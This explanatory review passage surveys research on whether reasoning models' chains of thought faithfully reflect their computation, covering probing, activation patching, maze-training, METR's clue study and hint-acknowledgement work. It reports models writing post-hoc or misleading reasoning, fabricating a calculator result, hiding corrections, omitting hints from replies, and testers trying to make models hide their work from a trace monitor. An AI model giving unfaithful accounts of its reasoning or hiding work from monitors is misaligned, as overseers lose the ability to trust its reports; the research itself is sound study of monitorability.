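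If a model always falls back on the same option, a probe could read its answer from the start, even though the model has worked nothing out. The gap between probe and reader might therefore be large on easy questions, small on hard ones that the model can solve, and large again on those it cannot. The last case may apply to R1 if it fell back on full rank whenever a matrix was too big, but nobody has run these tests on OMEGA's traces.

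The two studies vary difficulty in different ways. OMEGA only makes the matrix larger, while the other study compares MMLU-Redux with GPQA-Diamond, a different kind of test. Some of the change in R1's gap may therefore come from the type of question rather than its difficulty.

### Answers that settle early

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used forced answering after every sentence of a trace to find the last point at which the answer changed. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. Averaged over four kinds of task, its answer changed in only 32% of cases, and it wrote about 760 more tokens after the last change. This average makes early decisions look more common than they are on mathematics, because one of the four tasks was choosing a software tool from a list, where the answer almost never changed.

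The researchers also tried three harder benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions; GPQA-Diamond; and the 2026 AIME, the American math competition. The table gives the share of tokens that follow the last change of answer, before and after the researchers smoothed out brief changes.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer never changed | Tokens after last change | The same, smoothed |
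|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% | 67.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% | 32.9% |

Smoothing can make the model appear to settle on an answer much earlier. Suppose forced answering on a matrix-rank trace gives 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, 3 after ten steps of equal length. The last change comes at step 8, with 20% of the trace remaining. If an answer must last for three steps before it counts, the brief return to 2 is ignored and the switch to 3 counts from step 5, with 50% remaining. The smoothed range of 32% to 67% therefore favours early decisions more than the unsmoothed range of 16% to 50%. The AIME figures may also rest on very few problems, since 8 and 3 out of 11 would give the same percentages.

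Humanity's Last Exam is the most useful of the three for studying failing traces, because nearly 95% of the answers were wrong. In 39.2% of the traces, the model kept the answer it gave before writing any reasoning throughout. Right answers can account for at most 5.2 of those percentage points, so between 36% and 41% of the failing traces ended with the answer the model would have given without any reasoning. In these traces, the written reasoning did not lead the model to its wrong answer, although it may have made the model more confident in it.

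In the other failing traces, the answer changed at least once, so an early hunch cannot account for most of the failures. Forced answering also records only the leading answer, so it would miss work that raised the model's preference for an already leading option from 30% to 95%.

Qwen3-4B's early answers are much less reliable when it has to produce a number than when it chooses from given options. With no smoothing, its answer stayed the same throughout 59% of traces on ordinary multiple-choice questions but only 19% of those on mathematics problems with numerical answers. Cutting out nearly all of the reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the numerical ones.

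### Can text track a belief that is already settled?

Datta and colleagues find that about half of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond comes after the answer has settled. This seems at first to contradict Boppana and colleagues, who find that R1's reasoning on the same benchmark is mostly genuine.

But a trace can state the model's answer as soon as the model reaches it and still continue long afterward. Suppose a model works out its answer in the first 40% of a trace, states it, and spends the remaining 60% checking it. By Datta and colleagues' measure, 60% of the tokens come after the last change in the answer. By Boppana and colleagues' measure, the gap could be close to zero, because the answer appears in the text at the same time as the probe can detect it. Sun and colleagues found many such traces among R1's correct answers.

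Averaging across traces can also make sudden decisions look gradual. If the model settles on an answer a tenth of the way through one trace, halfway through another and near the end of a third, the probe's average accuracy will climb steadily even though the answer changed all at once in each trace.

Boppana and colleagues' own results on GPQA-Diamond are consistent with this. When they stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident, it used half as many tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. Model size may account for some of the remaining difference, since Qwen3-4B is far smaller than R1.

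### Two verdicts on simple arithmetic

Arithmetic allows a more detailed test, because researchers know which intermediate results a model needs. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They showed the models examples of how to write out the steps, which for this problem meant finding B = 5 and then A = 6. They trained probes to read the value of each letter at every point in the text.

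Before Qwen2.5-7B began its working on problems of this kind, the probes could read the value of B about half the time and that of A only 18% of the time. During the working, they could read both almost every time, usually a few tokens before the model wrote the value. They never reliably read the value of a letter that the answer did not depend on, so the model does not seem to have worked out everything in advance.

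Kudo and colleagues next replaced some of the model's activations with those from a different problem. This often changed the model's answer to the other problem's answer when the replaced activations came from the written working, but had little effect when they came from the question. They conclude that the models calculate as they write and that their working is faithful.

The replacement experiment is important to this conclusion because the linear probes alone could have missed an answer that was present in another form. A linear probe detects a simple pattern at a single token. When Boppana and colleagues tried linear probes on R1, the probes predicted the final answer only 32% of the time, compared with 88% for a probe that combined information from many tokens.

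These models solved nearly all the problems, so the study has few failing traces. In the errors the researchers examined from Llama 3.2 3B, the probe had often read the correct value before the model wrote a wrong one. A wrong number in a trace therefore doesn't prove that the model never calculated the right one.

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, reports more mixed results. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in stages. For 111 + 435, for example, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. They changed a number in the working, such as 511 to 611, and checked whether the model's next result changed to match. It did so only 39.3% of the time, averaged over five types of step. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the altered number only about half the time.

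The researchers read 60 continuations that the model wrote after they had introduced a mistake into its working. The model openly corrected the mistake in 73% of them, followed it through to a wrong answer in 3%, and reached the right answer without acknowledging it in 23%. One of the unacknowledged cases began with 252 + 175, and the researchers had changed the 100 in the working to 500. The model then wrote 252 + 500 − 325, which gives the correct total of 427.

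That line is correct arithmetic, and Sun and colleagues' labeller would count it as a correct computation. Yet the model could hardly have chosen 325 without already having the total. An arithmetic check that can catch a false cosine would still miss this kind of working backwards.

### When the test changes the result

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model was detecting their changes and getting its numbers from somewhere else. To test this, they recorded its attention patterns on unaltered problems and forced it to use them on altered ones. This raised the rate at which the model followed the altered number at the second addition from 21.1% to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from other altered problems, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the attention patterns does not by itself explain the increase.

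The model may therefore use a written number in ordinary work but not when the number looks wrong. If so, some of the steps that Zhao and colleagues call decorative may matter when nobody alters them.

Forcing a model's attention is also an intervention, so 73.3% is not the natural rate either. Most other steps showed a weaker effect. The experiment still helps explain why the two arithmetic studies differ. Kudo and colleagues replaced activations inside the model, while Kang and colleagues first changed the text, which meant the model's early layers could detect the change. When they instead replaced activations in the middle layers, the model followed the altered number much more often.

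The tasks differ as well. Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because a model may be able to do it without written steps, and so could still find the answer when the steps look wrong. A model is unlikely to find the rank of a nine-row matrix without written steps, so it should depend more on what it has written. Each operation is still easy, so if someone changes an entry in the first round of row subtractions, the model can recalculate it from the rows in the question. By the sixth round, the rows it needs are results from earlier in the trace, and it would have to redo much of the elimination to check them.

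## How far can a failing trace be trusted as a record of the model's reasoning?

When Sun and colleagues inferred from DeepSeek-R1's failing traces that it was reluctant to calculate, they treated the traces as an account of how the model worked. Many researchers do the same. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 21.7% had a method or safety argument that depended on traces matching the model's computation. One of their examples is diagnosing a model's errors by reading its trace. Researchers disagree about whether traces are reliable enough for this, and most of their evidence comes from traces that led to correct answers.

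### What would make a trace an explanation?

Barez and colleagues set four conditions. In the earlier example, a model calculates 4 − 2 × 2 as 1, turns the second row of a small matrix into (0, 1, 0), and gives the rank as 3 instead of 2.

- **Causal relevance.** Each step must matter to the answer. If the model would still answer 3 after someone corrected the row to (0, 0, 0), the step was irrelevant.
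- **Causal dependence.** The answer must come from the written reasoning. It does not if the model answered 3 because it saw three rows.
- **Completeness.** The trace must disclose every critical cause of the answer, such as a habit of assuming full rank.
- **Soundness.** The steps must meet the standards of correct reasoning. These do not, because 4 − 2 × 2 is 0.

Almost every failing trace violates the soundness condition, so the other three conditions matter more for diagnosis. A reader cannot check those three from the text alone, because the trace above would look the same whether the slip caused the answer of 3 or that answer was fixed beforehand.

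Barez and colleagues also call a trace "actively misleading" if it gives reasons for an answer the model took from a hint, because the process it describes did not decide the answer. They describe a trace that omits a shortcut as "lossy, not false". They expect omissions to be routine, because a network does many things in parallel while text is a single sequence. For example, when dividing 24 by 3, a model may recall the answer, recognise the 8 times table and carry out the division at the same time, but write down only one of these.

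### Traces that help without meaning anything

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) argues that a trace can make a model more accurate without meaning anything to a reader. Its main evidence is an experiment in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) that trained small language models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of the standard A* algorithm's search through it, and a correct path. A program can check every line of such a record, which is not possible with R1's prose.

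The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of new mazes the models solved.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No record | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
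| Randomly placed walls | Same type | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped records never wrote a valid record for the maze they were given, yet they did as well as the others or better. One possible reason is that each extra token gives the network another pass through its layers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that solved complex tasks after writing only dots.

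The experiment shows that meaningless text can help a model trained on it, but not that R1's text is meaningless. R1 began as an ordinary language model, and its developers trained it partly on readable traces. Bachmann and colleagues helped a small model by giving it part of a larger model's trace, and the small model also seems to have used the text's content. Kambhampati and colleagues allow that some passages may be interpretable, but they argue that this may be accidental, so readers should not rely on it when deciding whether to trust an answer.

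Difficulty also mattered in the maze experiment, where a model trained on correct records produced valid records for 93.2% of its correct paths on the easiest mazes but 51.8% on the hardest. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the algorithm's style but not its mechanism. However, occasional errors in following the algorithm could also explain much of the drop, because a single illegal operation invalidates a whole record and harder mazes need longer records. If the easiest records are about 500 tokens long and the hardest about 4,250, a constant error rate per token would by itself reduce 93% to about 55%.

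A later stage of training is more worrying for readers of R1's traces because it resembles how R1 learned to reason. The researchers rewarded the models only for correct paths. In the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. But the records of the model trained on mazes without loops stayed about 98% valid on mazes of that type.

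### Work that has to be written down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for trusting traces on hard problems. Inside a model, information about a token moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To send a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write a token and then read it. A long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, must therefore pass through the text. Models tend to use words with their ordinary meanings because they learn from so much human writing, though the text could in principle be a private code.

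Developers usually reward a model's answer and not its trace. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that nothing ensures the trace is valid. Korbak and colleagues point out that there is also little pressure to make the trace look good, so it may contain things that training discourages in the model's replies. These could include admissions of guessing.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether the work a model must do to reach an answer appears in its reasoning trace. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that each model had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers, so a lucky guess was unlikely, and a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright. Others had to be worked out,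 such as a note in computer code that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

METR measured how often each model could work out a clue without writing anything, and counted the clue as needing written work if the model succeeded at most 1% of the time. OpenAI's o3 then judged whether each trace either mentioned the clue or showed every major step in working it out. A trace could pass even if it said the numbers came from a dream, as long as it showed the calculation.

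Among 21,272 traces in which using the clue required written work, METR found only three that plausibly failed to show that work. Professional prompt writers spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their work, without changing this result. When the clue was easy, the traces often left out both the clue and the working. Even when the clue was complex, the models did not reliably say they had used it.

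o3, without seeing the clue, could also usually tell from the trace whether a model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the traces in which the model had really solved the problem. It did about as well on clues that needed no written work, so a trace can reveal what a model did even when it leaves out important steps.

The low failure count depends partly on o3, because people checked only the traces it flagged. The task was also artificial, since the prompts pushed the models to use the clues. The main limitation for failing traces is that METR studied runs in which the model used the clue to reach the right answer. A model normally has to do the work to get there, but it can give a wrong answer without doing any. With a nine-row matrix, for example, a model would probably have to write down much of the elimination to complete it, but it could answer 9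 because it sees nine rows, without needing to write anything down.

If a failing trace on a large matrix contains no elimination, the argument implies that the model probably did not complete one internally either. This inference is much weaker for a three-row matrix.

### Illogical steps and right answers

A trace can also fail to justify its answer, even when the answer is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) studied six models' solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode off, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it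 had found no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. Its answer, *n* = 1, was correct, but the trace contained no such examination.

The researchers kept only right answers and left out problems whose answers were easy to guess. A language model looked for unacknowledged leaps, meaning clearly illogical steps that the written argument needed, and the researchers reviewed the solutions it flagged. They compared a reasoning model with an ordinary one from each of three developers: DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B-Preview with Qwen 72B, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off. The reasoning models made these leaps less often in all three pairs, by 17.1 percentage points overall. The number of right answers ranged from 41 for Qwen 72B to 172 for R1, so the rates for individual models are uncertain.

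The leaps tended to recur on the same problems, so they were not random lapses. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed leap, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also classed such steps in their own solutions as illogical when the researchers asked about them separately.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one. An argument with a bad step does not support the answer, whatever happened inside the model, but even a good argument may not be the one the model used.

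The reader of a failing trace knows that the answer is wrong and needs to know whether the bad step caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues left out wrong answers because an illogical step before a wrong answer may simply be a mistake.

Another of their experiments does include wrong answers. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether India's Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to answer no to both. One trace compared the places' hemispheres, while the other rejected the comparison because they are on different continents. Each argument seems plausible alone, but a bias towards "no" explains both answers better, and neither trace mentions that bias.

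The researchers found this kind of inconsistency in 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1. These are shares of all pairs, so they do not show what share of R1's wrong answers had a hidden cause. Some inconsistencies may occur because the model recalls different facts when the wording changes.

According to Arcuschin and colleagues, nostalgebraist's 2024 post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that other methods of explaining a model face similar doubts about faithfulness and give less expressive explanations.

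### What a conjecture or a computation can show

An admission of guessing and a written-out calculation are different kinds of evidence. The table gives invented figures for a model that guessed half of its wrong ranks and reached the other half through failed calculations. Each row gives the chance that an answer was a guess, based only on whether the trace has the feature listed in that row.

| What the trace contains | Share of guessed answers | Share of calculated answers | Chance that the answer was a guess |
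|---|---|---|---|
| An admission of guessing | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| No admission of guessing | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| A full elimination that gives the answer | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| No full elimination that gives the answer | 95% | 20% | 83% |

In this example, an admission of guessing is strong evidence that the model guessed, but there is still a 30% chance that it guessed when it admits nothing. A full elimination of the other answers is strong evidence of calculation only if models rarely write one to fit an answer they have already chosen.

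A model can also report a calculation without showing it. If it writes "I computed the determinant and got 0", Sun and colleagues' labeller can check the result and might well count it as a correct computation. But the model could have guessed the 0, much as Claude made up a cosine that it said came from a calculator. A separate label for reported calculations would distinguish them from row subtractions in which the reader can see every number.

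A trace can also sound like guesswork when the model is doing more than guessing. "Maybe the rank is 8" could rest on a rough estimate that never appears in the text, like those Dai and Fan found with their probes. Or the model may have learned the phrase from human solutions and written it while still calculating.

These differences could affect the trend that Sun and colleagues found. Suppose a model guesses on half of its failures at every matrix size, but its traces show 20% of those guesses on small matrices and 60% on large ones. Visible guessing would rise from 10% to 30% of failures, even though the model guessed at the same rate. METR's results make this plausible, because the traces were more informative when the clues were harder. Part of the rise in conjecture could therefore come from R1's traces showing more of its guesses.

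The bias for calculation is probably in the opposite direction. A model can do some of the elimination on a three-row matrix without writing it down, but much less of it on a nine-row matrix. The trace would then understate calculation mainly on small matrices, so the real fall in calculation as matrices get larger could be steeper than the labels show.

### When readers see only a summary

Repeating Sun and colleagues' analysis on the leading commercial models would require raw chains of thought, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026). When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about points in a plane, the company released a "rewritten summary" of the trace, prepared by two experts with another OpenAI model. Researchers can still read full traces from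 open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

A reader who sees only the final reply may miss a lot that appears in the trace. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put misleading hints into multiple-choice questions for 12 open reasoning models and examined cases where a hint had changed the answer. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement in their replies. Replies may also omit it because they are short, and a keyword search can count a passing mention as an acknowledgement. Under a more careful classification method, acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so a finding about how openly R1 reports its reasoning in its traces may not apply to another model.

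A summary can also change the mix of steps. Suppose a trace has 6,000 tokens of computation and 4,000 of other text. If a summariser keeps one in twenty of the computation tokens and one in five of the others, the summary will have 300 tokens of computation and 800 of other text, and computation's share will fall from 60% to 27%. If the summariser cuts long calculations more heavily than short ones, the share will also fall as matrices grow, even if the model calculates just as much.

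Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw answers they could not check themselves. They were more likely to trust an answer, right or wrong, when it came with a reasoning trace or a summary of one.
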